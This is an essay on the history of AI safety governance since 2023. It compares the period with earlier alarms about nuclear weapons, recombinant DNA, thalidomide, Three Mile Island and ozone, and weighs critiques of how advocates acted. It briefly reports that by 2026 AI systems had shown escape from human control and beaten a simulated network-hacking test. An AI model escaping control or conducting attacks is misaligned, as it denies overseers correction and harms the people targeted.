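Most of the measures that survived demanded little of companies or governments. TIME reports that British officials negotiating access in 2023 first asked for model weights. The companies refused, and the officials realized they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. Because the arrangement required so little of the companies, they had little reason to pull out. Other governments could also copy it easily. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more institutes within two years. Leicht makes the related point that a proposal that demands little can pass quietly with support from both parties, while one that demands more gives somebody a reason to attack it.

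But the reporting requirement in Biden's order did not last, even though it meant only some paperwork for a few rich companies. Statutes are not always safe either, as Colorado showed. The EU's systemic-risk duties are neither cheap nor voluntary, yet they took effect on schedule. Anthropic's promise to stop was voluntary and cost little at first, and the company dropped it once keeping it might have become expensive.

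A better guide to which measures last may be whether the people who can end them have a use for them. Trump could have closed the American testing center as easily as he ended the reports, but his officials wanted it to examine DeepSeek's models and, later, new American ones. They saw no such use for the reports in January 2025. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on eight cases, all prominent.

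## What earlier technological alarms left behind

Earlier alarms about technology roughly test the idea that measures last when the people who could end them find them useful. Fear of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, the drug thalidomide, reactor accidents and damage to the ozone layer all led to new institutions or laws, most of which still exist. These took months or a couple of years to set up where an established national body or industry could take on the work, while international institutions took more than a decade.

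### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem rises and falls in a pattern that has little to do with how bad the problem is. His article was about the environment, and the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of it. Downs described five stages:

1. Some experts or interest groups worry about a problem that most people ignore.
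2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged, feel threatened or become bored, and usually another problem replaces it.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

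Downs thought that institutions founded during the alarm "almost always persist" and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration had founded in 1964 to fight poverty. But President Richard Nixon began dismantling it in 1973, and Congress replaced it within three years of Downs's article. Head Start, a preschool program that the office had launched, continued for decades in another department.

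Such replacements are common. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) classified 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982 as new bodies, replacements or abolitions. In five policy areas, these changes were on average 66 percent more common after the busiest decade than before it. More of the later changes were replacements. In commerce, for instance, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. One reason is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time, and later have to fix them.

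These figures support Downs's view that government stays more active on a problem after the alarm than it was before. They do not show how many institutions survived, because abolishing one also counts as a change. They do suggest that the renaming of the British and American AI institutes was fairly ordinary.

### Five alarms compared

| Alarm | Time until the main institutions | Who ran them | Could they bind anyone? | Do they still exist? |
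|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, August 1945 | 12 years to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); almost 25 until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect | Member governments and the IAEA's staff | Yes, mainly treaty members without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Scientists' letter on recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Under 3 months to an advisory committee; 2 years to guidelines | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Researchers who took NIH money | The guidelines do; NIH replaced the committee in 2019 |
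| Withdrawal of thalidomide in West Germany, November 1961 | 11 months to a new US drug law | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes, all companies selling medicines in the United States | Yes |
| Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | 9 months to an inspection institute | Nuclear power companies | Not by law | Yes |
| Prediction of ozone loss, June 1974 | 13 years to the Montreal Protocol | Member governments | Yes, countries that joined | Yes |

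### Nuclear weapons

At first, the United States tried to put nuclear technology under international control. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on the most important nuclear activities. The authority would own or run the dangerous facilities, so it would depend less on inspecting facilities run by others. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations in June and made an important addition, guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto.

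Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. On 31 December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan was dead by early 1947.

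Resolving the dispute over the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The United States was also enlarging its own arsenal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

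Many people who study AI treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's view that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. China could reasonably make this objection to an American plan to limit AI while American companies are ahead.

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious agency in December 1953. It would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy as well as control them, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to join. Eighty-one nations approved its statute in October 1956, and the agency began in July 1957, according to the IAEA's *History*.

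The IAEA could do very little at first. David Fischer, who was on its staff from the beginning, recalls in *Looking back* that in 1957 it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Safeguards are checks that countries are not using civilian nuclear material for weapons. Fischer says the agency had no early prospect of doing any of the four main jobs Eisenhower had intended for it. It found other work that its statute did not mention, such as technical help for developing countries.

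In 1961 the IAEA adopted its first safeguards document, which the Rising Powers Initiative describes as the first common standard for safeguards. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. By 1971 the agency had launched two comprehensive safeguards systems.

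Governments founded the IAEA before they agreed on what it should inspect. Fischer remembers a governing board so polarized by the Cold War that it spent week-long meetings arguing about questions such as who should represent China. This history weakens one objection to an IAEA for AI. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), critics say that governments agreed on the scale of the nuclear problem in 1957 and do not agree about AI today. Agreement on what the IAEA should inspect came mainly because relations between the superpowers improved, so an early AI agency might also have to wait years for useful work.

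The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, but in May 2026 a conference to review it ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran in the final document, while Iran objected that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The conference president called the failure "disastrous", though members restated their general support for the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional dispute blocked agreement, as one did in 2015 and 2022. The treaty and the inspections do not legally depend on these conferences, but countries may see less reason to accept inspectors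 if doing so does not protect them from attack.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but one such experiment increased fears that genes for cancer or drug resistance could cross between species and escape from laboratories, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes.

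In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

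The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists from several countries. Donald Fredrickson remembers it as "both exciting and confusing" in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The participants decided that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments, but that scientists should still not attempt a few experiments. NIH had already set up an advisory committee. It met straight after the conference and spent a year writing the detailed guidelines that NIH published in 1976.

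NIH could make researchers follow the guidelines by threatening their grants, but private companies could legally ignore them. Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. Over the next few years NIH relaxed the rules considerably, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had a much harder task than Berg and his colleagues, who were asking their own field, then still small, to give up a few kinds of experiment for less than a year. Several of Berg's group did such research themselves. The moratorium had a natural end, because a conference would decide what came next, and a single government agency paid for much of the work.

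Above all, no one was yet selling a product that a moratorium on recombinant DNA research could threaten. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the participants' statement, notes that the new techniques had no practical applications yet. In 1976 the venture capitalist Robert Swanson and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist who had helped develop the techniques, founded Genentech, the first large company based on them. A moratorium proposed a few years later would probably have met much more resistance. By March 2023, ChatGPT had been on the market for four months, and OpenAI's competitors were rushing to catch up.

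### Thalidomide and Three Mile Island

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, many of them in West Germany, where the manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. The FDA had never approved it, because Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, was not satisfied with the evidence that it was safe. In July 1962 the Washington Post told her story, and less than three months later President Kennedy signed a new drug law.

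Congress moved so quickly because it already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices. Congress dropped most of his measures on prices but kept a requirement that companies prove their medicines work. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was effective as a sedative. Kingdon later described this pattern, in which advocates attach a proposal they already have to a new problem.

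The 1962 law also required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new medicine. Under a 1938 law, passed after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans, they could sell it unless the agency objected in time. The United States therefore took two scandals and about 25 years to reach the system that Gary Marcus recommended for AI in 2023. Among the bills that would let the US government block a dangerous AI model, only the MONITOR Act resembles the 1962 law, and the others are closer to the 1938 rule.

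In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released a small amount of radiation. The accident killed nobody directly, but it terrified people who lived nearby. That December American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade.

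The industry's insurer takes the institute's grades into account when setting premiums, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The institute cannot fine a company or close a plant, but a company that ignores its advice risks trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. The companies accepted this partly because a second accident at any plant could have turned the public against every plant.

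AI companies have a similar interest in preventing one another's accidents, but copying the institute would be difficult. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing their methods to other companies' engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and no federal regulator has clear legal power to shut down their models. The outside auditors that six AI companies promised to hire by the end of 2026 could do some of the institute's work, but with less power behind them.

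### The ozone layer

In a June 1974 paper, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone that could be blamed on CFCs. As with Asilomar, a warning was enough to produce some action.

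CFCs were easy to give up in spray cans because substitutes were cheap. They were harder to replace in refrigeration and industrial cleaning. In the early 1980s American officials lost interest, while world production of CFCs began rising again. In March 1985 governments signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

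Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They had measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole and a convincing theory that CFCs could destroy ozone, but no proof that CFCs had caused the hole. The strongest evidence for that came out only after they had signed.

The Montreal Protocol became much stronger with time. Members regularly review the science, and they can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without sending the change back to every parliament. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the UN eventually joined. The small number of companies making most of the world's CFCs also helped. The largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986 and could expect to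 sell the replacements. A few companies also lead in AI, but none has a safer substitute that does the same job.

### How well Downs's cycle fits

Downs was right that institutions tend to persist, but they can appear later than he suggested. The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol all came well after the first alarm, usually after something new had happened. Baruch's proposal, the boldest from the peak of the nuclear alarm, left no institution. People also lost interest for different reasons. Rising costs explain the lull over CFCs fairly well, but scientists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA because the danger looked smaller.

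AI fits the cycle only partly. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited either many people or powerful ones, and were not exciting in themselves. AI has powerful beneficiaries, but the catastrophe people fear has not hurt anyone yet, and new models keep the subject exciting. Interest also rose and fell after 2023 mainly among politicians. Few Americans called AI the country's most important problem even at the height of the alarm, while the share more concerned than excited about it stayed near half.

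The cases better support the idea that institutions last when they are useful to those who could end them. Scientists preferred NIH's guidelines to a law, nuclear companies wanted to avoid another accident, and both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Nixon had no comparable use for Johnson's antipoverty office. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any surviving institution is useful to somebody.

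### What the comparison says about 2023

Britain and the United States had AI testing institutes within a year of ChatGPT's release, about as quickly as Congress acted after thalidomide and the nuclear industry acted after Three Mile Island. The lack of an international AI agency three and a half years after OpenAI proposed one is also normal. At the same point after Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan had failed and the IAEA was more than eight years away. The delay alone does not show that the international effort has failed.

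The strongest institutions to come out of earlier alarms followed deaths, injuries or damage that scientists had measured. The 2023 surge, like Asilomar, rested on warnings rather than visible harm, and it too mostly produced guidelines and testing, without a general power to stop anyone. The accidents of 2026 are more like Three Mile Island, because they frightened people who understood the technology but killed no one. If the older pattern holds, they are more likely to lead to inspections and audits than to a treaty.

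But the pattern may not hold for AI, which changes much faster. The basic chemistry of CFCs was the same in 1987 as in 1974, so negotiators could take 13 years and still regulate the right thing. Within months, AI went from never beating AISI's hardest simulated network to beating it in every completed run. If an AI agency took as long as the IAEA to carry out its first inspection, that inspection would happen in about 2040.

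Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Governments controlled nuclear work, whereas private companies develop most AI and more of them can afford to enter the field. A country that can survive an attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Some of the differences they listed in 2021 are now out of date. They described AI as open and widely shared, but the leading companies now keep their strongest models to themselves. They also thought AI's dangers would seem subtle or fantastic, but the danger of its use in hacking no longer does.

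They also warn that their history is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Five cases are not much better, particularly when people remember them because they left something behind. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, lists alarms he considers false, including mass famine, overpopulation and the exhaustion of oil. He includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is a poor example, since the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. But he is right about many of the others. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics* reports that by the early 1980s events had discredited popular forecasts that the world would soon run out of food and other resources.

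Peters and Hogwood avoided part of this problem by not picking famous cases, but their study starts from government activity, so it would omit any alarm that produced none. Nobody seems to have a complete list of technological alarms, and without one it is impossible to say how often they lead to lasting institutions. An institution can also last without being a good one. Fears of overpopulation influenced China's one-child policy, which the government kept for about 35 years.

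## The argument that the opening was wasted

Congress could pass a drug law within a year of the thalidomide scandal because Senator Kefauver already had a bill. People who worried about AI catastrophe had no such bill in 2023, and some of them later concluded that they had wasted the best opportunity they would get. They argue that advocates had no plans ready, asked for too little, put research ahead of advocacy, and won gains that were easy to undo.

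### No bill to hand over

In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), the LessWrong user Ras1513 made the complaint about planning. Ras1513 did not think technical researchers should have dropped their work, but could not see why nobody else had spent ten or fifteen years preparing for public attention. Others could have trained spokespeople, written answers to the obvious objections and built political contacts. Twenty years was even long enough to educate people and get them into important policy jobs, as the Federalist Society has done with conservative lawyers in the United States.

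Akash, who was working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, he says the staffers were eager to learn, and many asked to see a draft of the licensing law he was talking about. He didn't have one, though he and his colleagues had written a paper of more than 20 pages for a Commerce Department consultation. Two staff members of the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, had met more than 50 congressional staffers but were still drafting a model bill when they recorded *Talking with people who speak to Congressional staffers*. Even the Blumenthal-Hawley outline of that September was only one page long, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

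Some people had prepared. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to Ras1513 that he had seen a flood of interest coming in 2022 and shifted much of his time from technical research to explaining the risks. He held back one finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4. Another commenter pointed to Jason Matheny, who helped write a national AI plan in 2016 and founded a technology policy center in Washington in 2018. By 2023 Matheny was running RAND, which helped draft Biden's executive order. A third commenter rejected the premise, arguing that two decades of groundwork explained why so many respected scientists now took the risk seriously. But one researcher admitted expecting support and demands to grow gradually together, and said that with more warning the community should have had "huge asks" ready.

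Even a well-drafted licensing bill would almost certainly have failed in 2023. Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House, so any law needed support from both parties. About one congressional office in ten told Akash that it might introduce AI legislation or take a central part in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help a bill along. The main benefit of a finished bill would have been to expose practical problems early, such as which department should run the new office, and to give later sponsors a draft to work from.

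The case for a missed opportunity is stronger in Britain. Sunak had a majority in the House of Commons and was personally alarmed, so he could probably have passed a short law giving the new institute a right to test models. He said that October that Britain would not rush to regulate, and there is no sign that anyone gave him a draft that might have changed his mind. Such a law might not have covered models that developers kept in the United States, but AISI would not have had to rely on goodwill alone when the White House asked companies in 2026 to hold models back.

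### Too timid and too private

Gabriel Alfour designed a lobbying campaign for ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, published in February 2026, he argues that most politicians had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He says policy groups acted as though politicians already knew the argument and needed careful persuasion, so the groups worried about looking respectable when they should have been explaining the danger. Before his campaign, he writes, experts warned him that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding rules.

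Akash's account supports much of this argument. He consulted 10 to 20 specialists in AI governance before going to Congress. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and a fairly prominent one told him not to go. In the meetings he usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a list of dangers, and he later wished he had emphasized it more. Staffers were much less skeptical than he had feared, and some were already worried. But many were glad that someone else was working on extinction risk and had no plans to work on it themselves. Blunter language would have helped inform staffers who didn't know about the risk, but it would not have moved AI ahead of their hundred other priorities.

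ControlAI's results are hard to judge. A defender of the campaign cites briefings for more than 150 British politicians and two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. A critic replied in the comments on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that 35 MPs signing a statement was not good evidence of success. The critic has a point, since signing requires very little of an MP and Britain still has no law on frontier models. But the campaign seems to have disproved the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen.

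Other critics think advocates should have gone to the voters rather than relying on private briefings, however blunt. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack by someone who feared AI, suggests that such violence may be a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. Leicht traces the lack of public pressure to an early choice to focus on persuading elites. AI safety shared this approach with effective altruism, the movement it grew out of, which tries to work out how to do the most good. As a result, politicians heard from experts but had little reason to think they would lose votes by ignoring the advice.

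The record of private persuasion does not settle the matter, because it produced opposite results in London and Washington. Specialists worked quietly on both Sunak's institute and Biden's reporting rule. The institute survived a change of government, but Biden's successor cancelled the rule within fifteen months of its introduction. The attitude of the incoming government mattered more than how advocates had approached the previous one. Private persuasion worked quickly in both places but produced no statute in either.

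Open political fights took longer but produced statutes in the European Union and California. However, California's eventual law followed an expert report and demanded much less than SB 1047, the failed bill that advocates had publicly fought for. The best example of public feeling influencing legislation is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against blocking state AI laws. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht attributes that result to opposition that senators believed was genuine, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn, and thinks the protest group PauseAI contributed very little. Public anger can evidently stop a bill, but there is no clear case yet of it producing a law on catastrophic risk.

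### Research before advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, blames the way the field divided its people between research and advocacy. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts from 2025, he estimates that there were three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and calls this ratio backwards. He argues that abstract research was necessary to build a new field but is largely done, and that good ideas need people to spread them and get them enacted.

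He calls the neglected ideas "orphaned policies", proposals that researchers publish and nobody turns into a usable document or takes to an official. One of his examples is an antitrust waiver, in which the government would promise not to prosecute AI companies for meeting to agree on safety standards. Lawyers proposed it in 2021. Four years later, by his account, nobody had drafted the letter that the responsible official would have to sign. Drafting it would have taken a lawyer a few days, though the letter might not have persuaded anyone. By September 2026 Amodei was asking the government for a similar waiver.

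Not everyone agrees that the field had plenty of proposals. One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* had the impression that it had very few requests to make of government until recently, but had not worked on AI governance in the earlier years. The commenter also knew of someone who was gaining influence in government and left to do research because the field had nothing to ask for. If that was typical, there was too little useful research in those years, and more advocates would have had little to propose. Akash replied that even the later lists of proposals were mostly headings such as "licensing", far less detailed than the text of a bill.

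These accounts are compatible. The field had people who could think of policies and a few who could talk to politicians, but hardly anyone who could draft the legal text. Moving researchers into lobbying would not have filled that gap, and one person replying to Ras1513 doubted that computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to people should be planning a media campaign. Some of the research also proved very practical. ARC Evals' work on scaling policies led to company frameworks, which lawmakers in California and New York then made compulsory. So Green-Lowe's complaint is right about drafting but less convincing about research in general.

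### Gains without a statute

Leicht argued in late 2024 that advocates should have concentrated on getting the new testing institutes more money and writing them into law. In his view, they instead used much of their goodwill on regulation, which gave opponents a reason to organize and made the institutes easier to attack.

His proposal was more realistic than licensing, and of the stronger measures that advocates might have secured in Washington, it probably came closest to passing. In 2024, Senate and House committees approved bills to establish the American institute, or a center like it, in law, and leading AI companies supported the idea. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and nobody can say whether more pressure would have won one in the last weeks of that Congress.

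It is less clear how much the law would have changed. The institute survived without one because Trump's officials found it useful, but it lost a stable director, regular publication and some of its independence from the White House. A statute that merely created the institute would not have protected any of these. A statute that also fixed the director's term and required the institute to publish its findings might have, but it would have attracted more opposition. The reporting rule for large training runs needed a statute far more, since it ended with Biden's order, but it had much less support in Congress.

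### Leicht against the activists

Leicht agrees with the activists that the approach of 2023 had stopped working by early 2025. By then, politicians believed they understood AI and no longer wanted neutral experts to explain it. The experts did not look neutral either, because their positions on SB 1047 were public. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden, while Democrats neither campaigned on it nor did much to defend it. Leicht did not think calling the cause "AI security" would help unless its supporters also changed their demands.

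Activists conclude from this that they need a mass movement. Leicht thinks one would do more harm than good. Useful policies change as the technology does, and a movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Campaigners for safer cars could point to falling road deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He expects other grievances, such as hostility to big companies, to take over any movement large enough to matter. Politicians who learned that safety funders had organized the protests might also dismiss genuine concern.

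Leicht prefers small groups that speak for a real constituency on a narrow issue. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation about child abuse images. Unions could do the same for jobs, and artists for copyright. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* partly supports his doubts. It finds little that unites striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of data centers and researchers who write about superintelligence. When a reader objected that a small group in San Francisco should not decide who discusses the danger, Leicht replied that he welcomed public involvement and opposed only the strategic building of a movement. He also rejects the activists' best-known demand, pausing AI, which he called "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* in March 2026.

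Some of his advice has aged badly. In February 2025 he warned advocates against another fight like the one over SB 1047, and suggested they might distance themselves from such bills. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws that year, and OpenAI later recommended them to Congress as models. He also saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, yet they sponsored or co-sponsored that year's three most developed proposals for a federal regulator. His point about changing demands is strong for a fixed compute threshold but weaker for independent testing before release, which advocates have wanted since 2023.

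### Events and groundwork in 2026

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that largely aimed to leave AI companies alone, as GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) describes. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and within weeks the model had moved an administration that three years of warnings had not.

The government then largely improvised. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts how it went from voluntary reviews to restrictions and back within June. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. The paper concluded in July that neither the government nor outside testing firms could yet examine models at scale. It still considered CAISI the right place to start, because CAISI had more AI expertise than any other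 part of the government.

So events mattered more than advocacy in getting the administration to act, but earlier work influenced how well it acted. Officials could build on a testing center and existing agreements with companies. They had no agreed criteria for holding a model back and no procedure for appeals, and they handled those parts worst. Ras1513's complaint about missing plans therefore applies at least as well to 2026, when a president was willing to act, as to 2023.

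Campaigners who think a lack of political will is now the main obstacle argue that a warning leads to good rules only if officials already understand the danger. Trump's June order is some evidence for this, because it selects models only by their hacking ability, the danger Mythos had made obvious. This narrow focus could do harm, because waiting for a frightening model is a much worse plan for biology than it was for hacking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that companies with early access to Mythos could find and repair flaws in their software within weeks, whereas vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare.

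Better evidence could settle parts of this dispute. White House drafts and messages from April to June 2026 would show whether officials started from earlier proposals or wrote their own. Congressional offices' records from 2023 might show that a member was ready to introduce a strong bill but gave up because there was no text. Advocates could test Alfour's claim by randomly assigning offices a blunt or a cautious briefing, then comparing which members later sponsored or voted for legislation. The best test of the value of groundwork would be a model that clearly helped people make biological weapons. If governments with tests and emergency plans already in place responded no better than those without them, the charge that advocates wasted 2023 would be much weaker.

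## The argument that the alarm went too far and provoked a backlash

Some critics think the mistake of 2023 was saying too much, rather than planning too little. They make three claims. The first is that the warnings went beyond the evidence, and the people who gave them lost their credibility as a result. The second is that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The third is that this talk united industry and politicians against all AI regulation. Critics often make these claims together, but any of them could be true without the others.

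### Predictions and credibility

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a Bloomberg column in May 2024 that the safety movement had "probably peaked in March 2023" with the pause letter, which he called a bad idea. He pointed mainly to the Senate roadmap published that month, which promised money for AI research and stressed the American lead over China, but also to better products that four leading companies had just released. He expected safety work to continue, but thought "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. *The death of the AI safety movement?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, reprints part of the column.

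Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, was harsher in two yearly reviews, Techdirt's *2023* and Techdirt's *2024*. She quotes Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, who did not expect people to survive the century and was not sure they would survive even the decade. The House of Lords still invited him to speak. She estimates that the effective altruism movement had put $1.6 billion into the cause by the end of 2024, so she sees it as an influence campaign by a few rich donors rather than a popular movement. About two-fifths of that sum came from a single gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute.

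Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is a list of proposed limits on computation. She reports that the Center for AI Safety once proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, took about 8 × 10^23. Another group wanted to prohibit the open release of models above 10^25, a level that Llama 3.1 passed a year after Llama 2's release. Anyone can still download both models, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to either. A limit can be a sensible precaution even if nothing goes wrong without it, but the people who proposed these limits should have been less sure where the danger began.

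The broader warnings are harder to fault. The pause letter asked about minds that might "eventually" replace people, and did not predict extinction by 2026. The Internet Governance Project's remark in June 2026 that "humans are still around" three years after the letter is therefore true but does not refute it. By the summer of 2026, two of the dangers in Biden's order, automated hacking and escape from human control, had become real.

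The Trump administration's early scorn for AI safety is not good evidence that the warnings lost officials' trust, because there is no sign that the officials who voiced it had believed the warnings in 2023. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". Platformer quotes all three. Among the public, the share worried that AI might end the human race barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

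In 2026, administration officials who had mocked pre-release testing adopted it within weeks of seeing Mythos, which is evidence that the alarm did no lasting damage to advocates' credibility. However, the officials were responding to one danger they could see, and the old contempt for "doomers" had not disappeared. The charge that advocates lost credibility therefore holds only in a fairly narrow sense. Some of them put numbers and dates on dangers they could not measure, which gave opponents an easy way to dismiss the other warnings.

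### Attention to present harms

In June 2023, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones would divert money and lawmakers' attention from the existing ones. On this view, politicians can attend to only a few problems, so time spent on rogue AI leaves less for people whom a faulty algorithm has denied a loan.

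Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be. Only the third experiment asked about all three.

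The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics predicted, but the result just missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. In every group in that experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

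This is good evidence about readers, but Buolamwini was talking about legislators and donors. Five headlines are also a much smaller dose than a year of news coverage. The records of 2023 help a little with both problems:

- Google searches for most of the best-known critics of present harms, and for their organizations, were about as common after the spring's warnings as before, or more so.
- Allowing for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright. Both effects were modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations.
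- The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.
- In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.
- Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models.

None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Searches and grants might have grown faster, since ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI. But a serious diversion of attention should have left some trace, and there is little sign of one apart from the copyright searches. One plausible reason, given in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, is that someone who starts to worry about one danger from AI tends to take the others more seriously too.

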